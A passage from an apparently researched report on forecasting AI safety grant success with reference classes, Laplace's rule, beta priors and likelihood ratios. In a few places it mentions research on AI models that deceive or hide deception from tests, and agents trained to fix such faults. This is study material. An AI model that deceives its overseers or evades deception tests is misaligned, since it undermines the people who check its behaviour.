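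| | Control | Recalled the past | Recalled the past and linked it to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 5.5 days | 5.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Average actual time | 6.8 days | 6.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Average size of the error, in either direction | 1.8 days | 2.0 days | 1.9 days |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |

Recalling the past didn't significantly change the predictions. Linking it to the task removed the optimism, because overestimates now balanced underestimates, but the errors were still just as large on average. This would help a funder predict the total for many grants, where the errors roughly cancel, but it would not help the funder choose between two applicants.

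The students' own record, taken literally, was also a poor forecast. They said they usually finished about one day before a deadline, but they finished this exercise several days early. A funder who copies a base rate without asking how the new project differs can be too pessimistic in the same way.

In the last study, other people predicted when these students would finish. These observers made more use of the students' past experience, and they overestimated the completion times. Grantmakers are also observers, so they may not need the correction that applicants need.

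### Budgets for construction projects

Buehler and colleagues note that the Sydney Opera House was supposed to open in 1963 at a cost of $7 million. A smaller version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million, more than 14 times the estimate. Famous cases like this can't be used to estimate the typical overrun for large construction projects, because people remember them for being extreme.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, turned Kahneman and Tversky's idea into a budgeting method for transport called reference class forecasting. Planners collect the cost overruns of similar past projects, then add an "uplift" to the new budget that is large enough to keep the risk of an overrun at a chosen level. Suppose that half of past rail lines cost at most 30% more than planned and four-fifths cost at most 55% more. A government that accepts a 50% risk of overrun would raise a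 $100 million budget to $130 million, and one that accepts only a 20% risk would raise it to $155 million. Kahneman and Tversky had recommended forecasting percentage overruns instead of total costs because percentages are easier to compare across different projects.

The uplift depends heavily on the data behind it. A project's overrun can be large against the first public estimate but small against the final contract budget, so planners have to measure past and new projects from the same point. Using one uplift for everyone also overcorrects the estimates of careful planners. Others may lower their initial estimates to offset it, particularly since some promoters deliberately understate costs to win approval. Grant applicants could similarly inflate their stated probabilities of success if a funder cut them all by a third.

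It is also hard to tell from results alone whether an uplift improved a forecast. If a rail line with a $130 million budget costs $128 million, the forecast may have been accurate, or the builders may have spent more because the money was available. A fairer test would apply the method to finished projects that were not in the reference class and compare its errors with those of the original estimates.

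### Training in the Good Judgment Project

The largest randomised evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament whose volunteers were compared with Open Philanthropy's staff above. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four tournaments that IARPA sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers forecast political and economic events, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a given date. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to less than an hour of training in looking for comparison classes, averaging several estimates, using statistical models and watching for common biases.

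| Tournament | Forecasters without training | Forecasters with training | Brier score without training | Brier score with training | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 152 | 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 194 | 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 116 | 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so for yes-or-no questions they are twice as large as the scores in the previous section. On the usual 0-to-1 scale, training improved the first year's score from about 0.21 to 0.19. This is a useful improvement for an hour's work, roughly equal to removing a constant error of 14 percentage points from every forecast. Mellers et al. analysed the first two years and found that training improved both calibration and resolution, so it did more than the instruction that removed the students' optimism.

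The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from learning about comparison classes. In the first year, Chang and colleagues gave another 113 volunteers a different course, which taught them to question their assumptions and imagine the best and worst cases. Their scores improved by 11%, about as much as those of the volunteers who had learned about comparison classes. From the second year, a single course combined the two kinds of training.

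In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick which of ten principles they had used. Forecasts explained with comparison classes had an average score of 0.17, much better than the 0.42 average for all forecasts explained with any of the principles (lower is better). Using comparison classes was the only principle with a statistically significant link to better accuracy. But forecasters chose when to use it, and they may have done so when a good comparison was easy to find. Such links can be misleading. For example, forecasts explained with another principle, reviewing past mistakes, scored worst of all (1.04), probably because people review their mistakes after doing badly.

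Part of the benefit may also have come from effort. In the first and third years, trained volunteers updated their forecasts more often, and according to the analysis, this accounted for some of their advantage. A grant reviewer who gives one probability before the project starts has no chance to update it. Still, trained volunteers were already ahead at the start of each tournament, so updating is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

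### Feedback for cancer experts and grant reviewers

The cancer specialists' trial found no significant benefit from feedback, but this does not necessarily contradict these results. The confidence intervals that Doussau and colleagues report are wide enough to include an improvement of 0.02 in the Brier score, about the size of the effect in the Good Judgment Project's first year.

The trial gave specialists feedback on their own forecasts of five completed trials rather than a success rate calculated from hundreds, so it did not test the use of a reference class. Five results are a poor guide to a base rate. If 40% of all trials succeed, a random sample of five will contain either at most one success or at least four about 42% of the time. The specialists were also already well calibrated, so they had little optimism for feedback to correct.

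A research funder has run a similar experiment on its own reviewers. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* reports that reviewers who received individual feedback did not agree on scores any more than those who received a general report. The trial measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it provides little evidence about forecasting, but it shows that a funder can randomise its reviewers during normal work.

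### Forecasting whether new research will work

Few of these tests resemble a speculative research grant, because they involve familiar tasks such as writing student essays and building railways. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a forecast with little relevant record behind it. They also reported that weather forecasters gave accurate ranges for the next day's temperature, which they attributed to repetition and prompt feedback. In most other studies, ranges that should have contained the true answer 98% of the time missed it more than 25% of the time. An AI safety grantmaker is in a much worse position than a weather forecaster, because it may take years to learn whether a new method worked.

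Chang and colleagues are more hopeful because, in their results, comparison classes seemed to help even with events that sceptics call unique, such as Greece leaving the eurozone. But those questions had clear answers that arrived within months. Many were also about whether something would change by a certain date, which a forecaster can often estimate from how rarely such changes happen. It is harder to find a comparable record for predicting whether a new way of detecting deception in AI models will work.

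The case for the outside view is therefore strongest for deadlines. Research teams hire people, wait for approvals and fall behind in much the same ways whatever they study. The case is weaker for technical results, where the clinical investigators' own opinions were informative. None of these experiments tested whether a reference class improves forecasts of who will use the research.

### A trial that a grantmaker could run

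A funder could use its own grants to test whether reference classes improve forecasts. After choosing projects but before work starts, it would write down two or three milestones for each, such as releasing a tool within a year and having outside users within two. It would then randomly split its reviewers into two groups and assign each grant to one reviewer from each group, who would forecast whether the project will reach its milestones. Reviewers in one group would work as usual. Those in the other would receive a base rate for each milestone and explain in writing how the project differs from the reference class, since the students who only recalled the past ignored it. Someone who doesn't know the forecasts would later score the outcomes.

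Making the forecasts after the funding decision avoids a selection problem. If the forecasts influenced the decision, the funder would see outcomes mostly for projects its reviewers had rated highly. The funder should also score the base rate by itself. If the base rate is as accurate as both groups of reviewers, they could make better use of their time on something other than forecasting.

The number of grants a trial needs depends on how much the base rate changes reviewers' forecasts. Suppose 35% of grants reach a milestone, and reviewers give an average forecast of 60% without the base rate and 40% with it. If every reviewer gave their group's average for every grant, about 80 grants would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in Brier scores. If the average without the base rate were 50%, the trial would need about 180. Real forecasts vary, so both numbers are minimums. The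 trial would also need a few dozen reviewers, because with only two in each group, one unusually good forecaster could decide the result. Neither the latest round of ACX Grants nor the Alignment Project's first group of grants is large enough, so several funders would probably have to pool their grants.

A quicker version could use finished grants and give the funder an answer within weeks. Reviewers who don't know how the projects turned out would read the original applications and forecast the results, with or without a base rate. The funder would have to exclude well-known projects. It would also need permission to share the applications of people whose grants went badly, because leaving those grants out would make the base rate too high.

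## Choosing a reference class for an AI safety grant

A funder that wants to start from a base rate has to choose a reference class, which is hard because every project belongs to many classes with different success rates, and nothing about the project itself settles which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and many regard it as a flaw in the theory that a probability is a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects other theories, including versions that treat a probability as a degree of belief. In his view, a probability is always relative to some description of the event. This removes the puzzle of which probability is the true one, but a funder still has to choose which description to use.

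### One grant and eight base rates

Suppose the testing tool is the first project of a new three-person team. The grant pays for AI safety research, but also for a technology project and a new organisation. If the team comes from a university, the grant also resembles an academic one. The table gives rates from the earlier sections that someone could cite for this grant.

| Reference class | What counted as success | Rate |
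|---|---|---|
| European Research Council projects | Breakthrough or major advance, according to experts | 71% |
| DARPA programmes begun in 1991 | Any transition | 67% |
| New US businesses | Still open after five years | 51% |
| Completed Rapid Innovation projects | Transition | 50% |
| Long-Term Future Fund grants | Met or beat expectations | 48% |
| ARPA-E projects | Attracted further funding | 25% |
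| Venture-backed start-ups | Returned more than five times the investment | 6% |
| Small industrial projects | Commercial success | 0.8% |

If the grant costs $100,000 and outside use is worth $1 million, these rates imply returns from $0.08 to $7.10 per dollar. A funder that requires $3 per dollar would approve the grant using any of the first five rates and reject it using any of the last three. An advocate and a sceptic could each cite a real record to support their position.

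### Tests for a usable class

A funder can rule out many of these rates by checking how each class was put together.

The reference class should use the same success criterion as the grant model. In this model, success means use by two outside laboratories or institutes, and only the DARPA and Rapid Innovation rates measure anything close to that.

The denominator should count every past project that reached the stage the new project is at now. The testing tool is still a proposal, so the funder should use the 42% success rate for all Rapid Innovation projects that were due, not the 50% rate for completed ones.

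Projects in the reference class should have passed a similar selection process, and acceptance rates alone can be a misleading guide to that. The Rapid Innovation Program and the third round of ACX Grants had acceptance rates of roughly 5% and 6%, but the Rapid Innovation Program favoured technology that a military user might soon want. A new team with no committed user would probably have done worse in that competition, so the programme's success rate is too high for such a team.

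Outcomes should be known for nearly every project in the reference class. Otherwise, a funder can get only a range of possible success rates from it, such as 48% to 74% for the Long-Term Future Fund.

Finally, the class needs enough cases. If half of the projects succeeded, the class needs about 100 projects for a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 60%. Small classes are even less informative about rare successes. A class of 20 projects with no successes is still compatible with a true rate of 16%.

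None of the eight classes passes every test. A funder can easily fix some failures by recounting the denominator or multiplying by the chance of success at a missing stage. Differences in selection are harder to correct because few funders publish what happened to the applicants they rejected.

### Narrow and wide classes

A reference class that matches the new project more closely usually contains fewer cases. Suppose a funder has complete records of 200 small AI safety grants, of which 30 (15%) led to outside use. Eight of the grants went to new teams building evaluation methods, and three of those (38%) succeeded. The confidence interval is 11% to 21% for the wide class and 14% to 69% for the narrow one. The narrow class fits the testing tool better, but its rate would have been 25% if one of the three successful grants had failed.

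The funder doesn't have to choose between them. It can treat the wide class as if it were a number of extra cases, k, added to the narrow one:

combined rate = (successes in narrow class + k × rate in wide class) / (cases in narrow class + k)

The right k depends on how much success rates differ between kinds of grant. If m is the average rate and s is the standard deviation of the rates across kinds of grant, a common approximation is k = m(1 − m)/s² − 1. With an average of 15% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, k is about 12, and the combined rate is (3 + 1.8)/20, or 24%. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, k is 50 and the combined rate is 18%. The narrow class counts for more when it has more cases or when rates differ more between kinds of grant.

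A funder should choose a narrow reference class before looking at how its grants turned out. Among 200 grants with a dozen recorded features, it is easy to find a group of eight whose success rate is high by chance. An applicant who describes the project as "a second-year tool by former laboratory staff" may have found such a group.

### Averaging several classes

When no single class fits well, a funder can average several. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, recommends listing the classes that seem relevant, estimating a probability from each, and weighting the estimates by relevance. He applied this method to the development of artificial general intelligence. The same steps work for a grant if the funder first converts every rate to the same success criterion.

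The table does this for the testing tool. The weights and the two guesses are only illustrations.

| Reference class | Published rate | Conversion to outside use | Converted rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small AI safety grants | 48% | Guess: outsiders use the work from a third of the successes | 16% | 50% |
| Academic grants | 71% | Guess: outsiders use the work from a fifth of the successes | 14% | 20% |
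| Defence projects | 50% | Include projects that were due but unfinished | 42% | 20% |
| Start-ups | 6% | None, although the criterion is stricter | 6% | 10% |

The weighted average of the converted rates is 20%. This calculation is correct if each weight is the funder's probability that the project will behave like a member of the corresponding reference class.

In this case, the conversion affects the average more than disagreements about the weights might. Without it, the same weights would give 49% instead of 20%. With the conversion, putting 70% of the weight on AI safety grants and 10% on each of the others would give 17%. Putting 50% on defence projects, 20% each on AI safety and academic grants, and 10% on start-ups would give 28%. Changing the guess about outside use of AI safety work from a third to a tenth has a similar effect, lowering the original average to 14%.

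Publishing the weight given to each reference class lets a colleague change one they disagree with and see how the result changes. It also discourages a reviewer from adjusting the weights until the result matches an earlier opinion. Davidson didn't find a precise formula useful for his four classes and combined them by judgment. This is reasonable when the evidence from each class is as weak as he thought his was, but it makes the result harder for others to check.

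### The case against the outside view

Some critics think this procedure gives a false impression of rigour when the new case differs in kind from the old ones. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on a mailing list in 2005. Yudkowsky maintained that an outside view needs past cases that are almost interchangeable with the new one. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that much looser comparisons can be useful. He argued that even predictions of supposedly unprecedented events form a class, and that someone could count how often they came true. Yudkowsky answered that a forecaster can't do this, because inventing a class that isn't immediately obvious doesn't produce an outside view.

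Yudkowsky developed the objection in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, a post on LessWrong. He accepts that students predict more accurately when they will finish their homework if they ask when they finished last time, because each assignment resembles many earlier ones. But he doubts that the method works for questions such as what happens when an AI system starts improving itself. Hanson had compared that event with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and extrapolated an economy that doubles every week or two. Another writer had grouped it with prophecies of a new world, none of which, he said, had come true. Yudkowsky could just as well have compared it with the origin of life. He calls this exchange "reference class tennis", because each person can choose a class that supports what he already believed.

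In the comments, Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the argument with one extrapolation. He regards inside and outside views as ends of a continuum. He cares whether the categories in a forecast have a good record of use, so he would ask critics to defend theirs, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", in the same way.

Critics also object to the term "outside view", because people now apply it to trend extrapolation, deference to experts and the feeling that an idea sounds too strange to be true. The experiments on reference classes don't support all of these methods. The critics would rather forecasters drop the term and name the method and data they used. Defenders answer that listeners can ask which outside view a speaker means, and that choosing a class takes judgment even in easy cases. For example, a student who predicts this year's lateness from last year's assumes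 that the two years are alike. Defenders also worry that people who stop using reference classes will replace them with worse reasoning about the details.

For grants, the two sides are largely compatible. Yudkowsky's post implies a practical test: a new case fits a reference class if it differs from the past cases no more than they differ from one another. An AI testing tool passes this test for delays, which have much the same causes in most research. But the test is easy to pass if the class is very mixed. Almost any technology would fit among the Rapid Innovation Program's projects, and because those projects vary so much, their average is a poor guide to any one of them.

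The funder has to rely more on technical argument to estimate whether the tool can detect deception in a model that is trying to hide it, because no earlier project in the eight classes studied a subject that might recognise the test. The critics' objection is strongest at this technical stage, which is a reason to use a separate probability for each stage and a wider range for this one.

### Goals that nobody has reached

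Some grants fund attempts at something no one has achieved, such as a proof that a large AI model has no hidden goals. The success rate so far is zero, but a funder that entered zero in its model would reject every such grant, including any that would have led to the first success.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to estimate the chance of an event from its record so far. For a goal with a record of failure, assume that each year has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before anyone tried, every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so values of p near zero become more likely as failures accumulate. The chance of success in the next year is the average of p, weighted by how well each value explains the failures:

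∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = [1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result, Laplace's rule of succession, equals the share of successes in the record once one imaginary success and one imaginary failure are added to it.

The estimate depends heavily on when the count of failed years begins. If a funder dates serious work on the goal from 2000, the count is 26 by 2026, and the chance of success in the next year is 1/28, or 3.6%. If it dates the work from 2014, the count is 12 and the chance is 1/14, or 7.1%. Over a three-year grant, the chance of success is 10% with the 2000 start date and 19% with the 2014 one. Someone who wants a higher estimate can therefore argue that the early work wasn't serious.

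Davidson identifies a worse problem. Before the first attempt, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for an ambitious goal. The ten-year figure also depends on the assumed length of each attempt, falling to 83% for two-year attempts and rising to 99% for one-month attempts.

### Setting the first-trial probability

Davidson's solution is to replace the initial 50% with a probability based on other ambitious projects. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, then after n failed years the chance in the next year is:

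1 / (N + n/v)

Here v, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. A high v means the forecaster is already confident about how hard the goal is, so failures lower the estimate only slightly. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. In the table, v stays at 1 and the first-trial probability varies.

| First-trial probability | Chance next year after 12 failed years | Chance next year after 26 failed years |
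|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| 1/50 | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 1/100 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

When the first-trial probability is low, the start date hardly matters, because a dozen extra failures are unsurprising. The choice of first-trial probability matters far more, and the forecaster needs reference classes to make it.

Davidson used four reference classes to estimate the annual chance of developing AGI. He considered the most relevant to be feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. His 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years, but a list of successes is biased, so he gave a conservative estimate of 1/300 a year and an optimistic one of 1/50. Technologies that transform work and society are rare, which suggested a ceiling of 1/130. A check on the method gave another ceiling of 1/100, because if scientists are pursuing ten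 transformative technologies at once, a higher figure for each would predict more breakthroughs per decade than he thought realistic. Mathematical conjectures, his fourth class, gave about 1/170.

His preferred range is 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He deliberately excludes evidence about how close AI research is to the goal. A safety funder could reuse the method, but an easier goal than AGI would justify a higher number.

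Conjectures have the best data of the four. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (AI Impacts, 2020) records when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were proposed and resolved. It uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which keeps unsolved conjectures in the data, and finds that half remained open after about 100 years. This implies a chance of resolution of roughly 0.7% a year, or about 2% over a three-year grant.

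The data closely fit a constant yearly chance of being resolved, so a conjecture that has been open for a century seems about as likely to be resolved next year as a new one. Under Laplace's rule, by contrast, each failure lowers the estimate. But AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort the result. For example, a conjecture proved within a month may never become notable enough for Wikipedia, which would make the class look harder than mathematics in general.

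These probabilities describe the whole field, but a grant model needs the chance that the grant produces the success. If 20 equally capable teams are pursuing a goal that the field has a 0.8% chance of reaching next year, each team's chance is 0.04%. Funding one of these teams might still be worthwhile if the goal is very valuable, but the funder may find it easier to estimate the probability and value of an intermediate result.

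### Old base rates when AI systems do research

All these rates come from research that people did largely without AI systems. If AI now does part of the work, a rate from 2015 may be wrong even for the same kind of project.

The clearest evidence of change comes from mathematics. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, introduces a test of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues such problems, chose them in August 2026 for their difficulty and importance. A solution counts only if it is a formal proof or disproof that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also tracks solutions by others.

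| Attempts counted | Problems solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt per problem, at most $300 each | 2 of 68 | 3% |
| Each of four other models, on the same terms | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all of Epoch's attempts, over $220,000 in total | 5 of 68 | 7% |
| Anyone, by any method, by 29 October 2026 | 17 of 68 | 25% |

Seventeen solutions in at most three months is far above the historical rate. Bloom's site lists 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved when the test began. Erdős died in 1996, so even the newest problems are about 30 years old. If the yearly chance of a solution had been constant, it could have been at most about 2%. At that rate, we would expect about 0.3 solutions to the 68 problems in three months, and Bloom had picked unusually hard problems.

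AI may not keep solving a quarter of hard problems every three months. Many of the solutions came from a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI, and the easiest of the 68 problems may have been solved first. Epoch's own test, however, may understate what AI can do, because the formal version of a proof can be very long. In an earlier case, formalising an 18-page proof took 1.2 million lines of code.

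The fixed list makes this a better reference class than most reports of AI discoveries. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success but hadn't disclosed how many.

AI safety research has a similar result for problems that existing tests can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and excessive agreement with users. The agents proposed training methods, tried them and kept improving their scores on a set of tests. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. On the seven faults for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea.

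The comparison with people is uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had up to eight hours to write an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The work also came partly from Anthropic, which makes the model behind the agents. Still, a grant to raise scores on existing safety tests is now much more likely to succeed technically than old records suggest. But the funder's money may add little, because someone else could easily do the same work. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 each per hour would cost under $1,000, plus computing time.

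Open-ended questions seem to have changed less. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and thousands of dollars for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they drew conclusions from small, hand-made datasets, abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and answered criticism mostly by adding caveats. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

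Two papers are far too few for a base rate, since an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail on both a quarter of the time. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, though Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one experiment with a different model. They plan further tests with newer models, so this result may not hold for long.

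AI could also raise measured success rates without making more projects succeed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A funder that counts finished papers would record these projects as successes. Such a funder should therefore be wary of a recent rise in delivery rates unless people outside the projects have also tested the results.

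For the testing tool, this evidence suggests changing the success rates for some stages but not others. AI agents can speed up the engineering, but building a good test for a poorly understood fault is closer to the open-ended work that they did badly. Chen and colleagues propose a division of labour in which people still choose or build the tests. If AI help raised the chance of meeting the technical goals from 60% to 80%, and a quarter of working tools still found outside users, the chance of use would rise from 15% to 20%. But faster engineering also helps rival teams. If more competition cut the share of working tools that find outside users to 15%, the chance of use would fall to 12%.

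Funders will find it hard to detect such changes in their own records. Suppose outsiders used the results of 10 of 50 grants from 2021–2023 and 15 of 50 from 2024–2026. The rate rose from 20% to 30%, but a difference at least this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Discarding the older grants would halve the funder's data, but counting them equally might produce an outdated rate. Giving them half the weight of the newer grants would put the rate at 27%. If the funder records the date and stage of every outcome, it can revise that weighting as more results arrive.

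## Turning a base rate into a model input

A base rate such as 12 successes in 18 is a count of past projects. A grant model needs the probability that one new project will succeed, and it helps to know how uncertain that probability is. The example below turns a count into a model input for an imaginary grant. Its numbers are illustrative, except those from the records in earlier sections.

### From a count to a distribution

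Of the 18 programmes that DARPA began in 1991, 12 transitioned. That is 67%, but 18 programmes are too few to rule out a true rate of 55% or 75%. Statisticians usually describe this uncertainty with a beta distribution, which gives a weight to every possible success rate p between 0 and 1:

weight of p ∝ pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

The mean of a Beta(a,b) distribution is a/(a + b). Laplace's rule starts from the uniform prior, Beta(1,1), which treats all success rates as equally likely. Each past success then adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. Twelve successes and six failures give Beta(13,7), with a mean of 65% and a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 47% and 81%. In Excel, BETA.INV(0.05,13,7) gives the lower limit and BETA.INV(0.95,13,7) gives the upper one.

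Open Philanthropy has applied the same method to its staff's forecasts. Prieto used a uniform prior to calculate the ranges on its calibration chart. If five of the eight predictions made with over 90% confidence came true, the result is Beta(6,4), with a 90% range of 34% to 83%. That whole range is below the confidence staff expressed.

For a single grant that either succeeds or fails, the expected value depends only on the mean of the funder's distribution for the success rate. A funder who is certain that the rate is 65% and one who thinks it could be anywhere from 47% to 81%, with a mean of 65%, should both multiply the value of success by 0.65. The width of the distribution matters when new results arrive, because they move an uncertain estimate further. It also matters when many grants depend on the same uncertain rate.

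### Discounting a poor match

DARPA's programmes differ from a small AI safety grant in budget, staff and purpose, so 18 of them are weaker evidence than 18 closely matching cases would be. A funder can allow for this by counting each past case as a fraction of a case. If each counts as a third, the 12 successes become 4 and the 6 failures become 2, which gives Beta(5,3). The mean falls only to 62.5%, but the 90% range widens to 34–87%. Statisticians call this a power prior, because it raises the likelihood of the data at each success rate to the power of one third.

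The discounted estimate responds faster to the funder's own experience. If the funder's first three similar grants all fail, Beta(13,7) becomes Beta(13,10), and its mean drops from 65% to 57%. The discounted Beta(5,3) becomes Beta(5,6), and its mean drops from 62.5% to 45%. The fraction is a judgment, so a funder should try several and see whether the decision changes.

Discounting makes an estimate less certain, but it doesn't correct a reference class that is too easy. If the funder leaves out DARPA's insertion programmes and consortia, which probably transition more easily, five successes in nine remain. These give a Beta(6,5) distribution with a mean of 55%, a larger change than the discount produced.

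Discounting also worsens the tendency of Laplace's rule to overestimate rare successes. Suppose none of 50 past grants produced a very large success. With a uniform prior, the estimate for the next grant is 1/52, or 1.9%. Counting each grant as a third of an observation raises the estimate to 5.4%, because the uniform prior has a mean of 50% and discounting the data moves the estimate back towards it. A funder of projects that rarely succeed should therefore start from a low prior. Beta(0.2,9.8), for example, has a mean of 2%. After the 50 failures, it gives an estimate of 0.3%, or 0.8% with the discount.

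### A worked grant

A new team asks for $300,000 to build a test for deception in AI models. Success means that a frontier AI developer or a public institute uses the test within two years. The applicants put the chance of this at 80%.

The funder splits success into delivery and use. For the chance of delivery, it draws on an experiment in which 66 researchers agreed to carry out an idea for pay and 43 (65%) finished. With a uniform prior and each case counted as a third of an observation, the mean is 64%, which is close enough that the funder keeps 65%. The DARPA figure is also 65%, by coincidence, but it can't serve as the chance of delivery because a transition is already a form of use.

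There is no record of how often outsiders use a safety test after a team delivers it, so the funder guesses 40%. In the Rapid Innovation Program, 65% of the technologies that worked were adopted by a user, but many of those projects were responses to military requests. The hypothetical tool in the first section had only a 17% chance of being used after delivery, though that figure was based on a stricter criterion.

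65% × 40% = 26%

The result depends at least as much on the guessed chance of use after delivery as on the data. If that chance were 20%, the result would be 13%. The 65% may also be too high for this team, because the researchers it is based on had only about three months of work to do and got the idea from someone else. If the team delivers after 20 months, a developer has only four months to adopt the test.

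### Adding the inside view

The 26% ignores everything particular to this team, including its own forecast. A likelihood ratio shows how much a piece of evidence should change the estimate. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the project will succeed, divided by the chance of seeing it if the project will fail. The calculation uses odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

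new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 26% is odds of 0.26/0.74, or 0.35. Evidence twice as common among successes as among failures would double the odds to 0.70, which is a probability of 41%.

To find the likelihood ratio of the applicants' forecast, the funder needs to know how well such forecasts separate successes from failures. AUC measures this. A common model assumes that the forecasts for successful projects follow a bell curve, and that the forecasts for failed projects follow another of the same width with a lower average. If d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then:

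AUC = Φ(d/√2)

likelihood ratio = exp(d × x − d²/2)

Here x is the number of standard deviations by which a forecast exceeds the average for failures. Clinical investigators' predictions of whether their treatments would work had an AUC of 0.76, which implies that d is almost exactly 1. A forecast equal to the average for successes has a likelihood ratio of exp(0.5), or 1.65, which raises the odds of success from 0.35 to 0.58 and the probability from 26% to 37%.

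Whether a forecast of 80% is typical of successful projects depends on what other applicants forecast. Suppose the funder's records show that applicants whose projects succeeded had forecast 80% on average, while those whose projects failed had forecast 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points in each group.

| Applicant's forecast | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the update |
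|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.61 | 18% |
| 72.5% | 1.00 | 26% |
| 80% | 1.65 | 37% |
| 95% | 4.48 | 61% |

Among such optimistic applicants, a forecast of 65% is evidence against success, and one of 72.5% is not evidence either way. The last row is the least reliable, because a bell curve fits poorly near 100%. Real forecasts also don't follow a bell curve closely. Benjamin and colleagues found that the investigators' most common forecast of a positive result was exactly 50%.

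The AUC has a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.85. A forecast typical of successes would raise the probability from 26% to only 29% if the AUC were 0.65, and to 51% if it were 0.85. The investigators' forecasts of finishing on time had an AUC of 0.55. At that AUC, a forecast typical of successes has a likelihood ratio of 1.02 and leaves the probability at 26%.

Neither AUC comes from forecasts of who will use research. If the applicants know more than the funder about building the test but nothing more about who will want it, the update should apply only to delivery. That raises delivery from 65% to 75% and overall success to 30%. The 37% estimate is generous because it assumes that applicants predict use as well as investigators predict medical results.

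The same method works for other evidence. Suppose the team has a letter from a developer offering to try the test. If 60% of projects that found a user had such a letter when they applied, and 20% of the others did, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the probability rises from 26% to 51%. But if developers sign these letters freely and 40% of the projects that found no user also had one, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises only to 35%. Funders who keep old applications could estimate these percentages by counting the letters instead of guessing.

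### From probability to decision

Suppose the funder values success at $2 million and requires at least $3 of value per dollar granted. The $2 million should include only what the grant adds. Robin Hood corrects for this with a separate factor. In an example from the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Robin Hood credits itself with half of a job-training programme's $9.2 million in benefits, which comes to $23 per dollar on a $200,000 grant.

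| Basis for the estimate | Probability of success | Value per dollar | Meets the $3 requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants' own forecast | 80% | $5.33 | Yes |
| Base rate updated with the forecast | 36.7% | $2.44 | No |
| Base rate alone | 26% | $1.73 | No |

The choice of probability can reverse a funding decision. The minimum return required of a grant should reflect what the money could achieve elsewhere. *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* (Karnofsky, 2016) discusses how Open Philanthropy sets this minimum.

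Working backwards from the requirement is often easier. The grant passes if its probability of success is at least 45%, since 45% of $2 million is three times $300,000. To raise the estimate from 26% to 45%, the funder needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 2.3. It can then check whether anything in the application is that much more common among successful projects than failed ones. In this example, a letter from a developer who rarely signs one would be enough, but the applicants' confidence would not.

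The funder can also change the grant. At 36.7%, the project would meet the requirement if it cost no more than about $244,000. The funder could also pay $150,000 at first and the rest only after delivery. At the base rate, this reduces the expected cost to about $248,000 and raises the value per dollar from $1.73 to $2.10, assuming that the split doesn't make the team less likely to succeed. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) reports that investment boards at the drug company GSK review a project's probability of success at each milestone, which has sometimes led them to agree on staged investment.

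### Counting the same evidence twice

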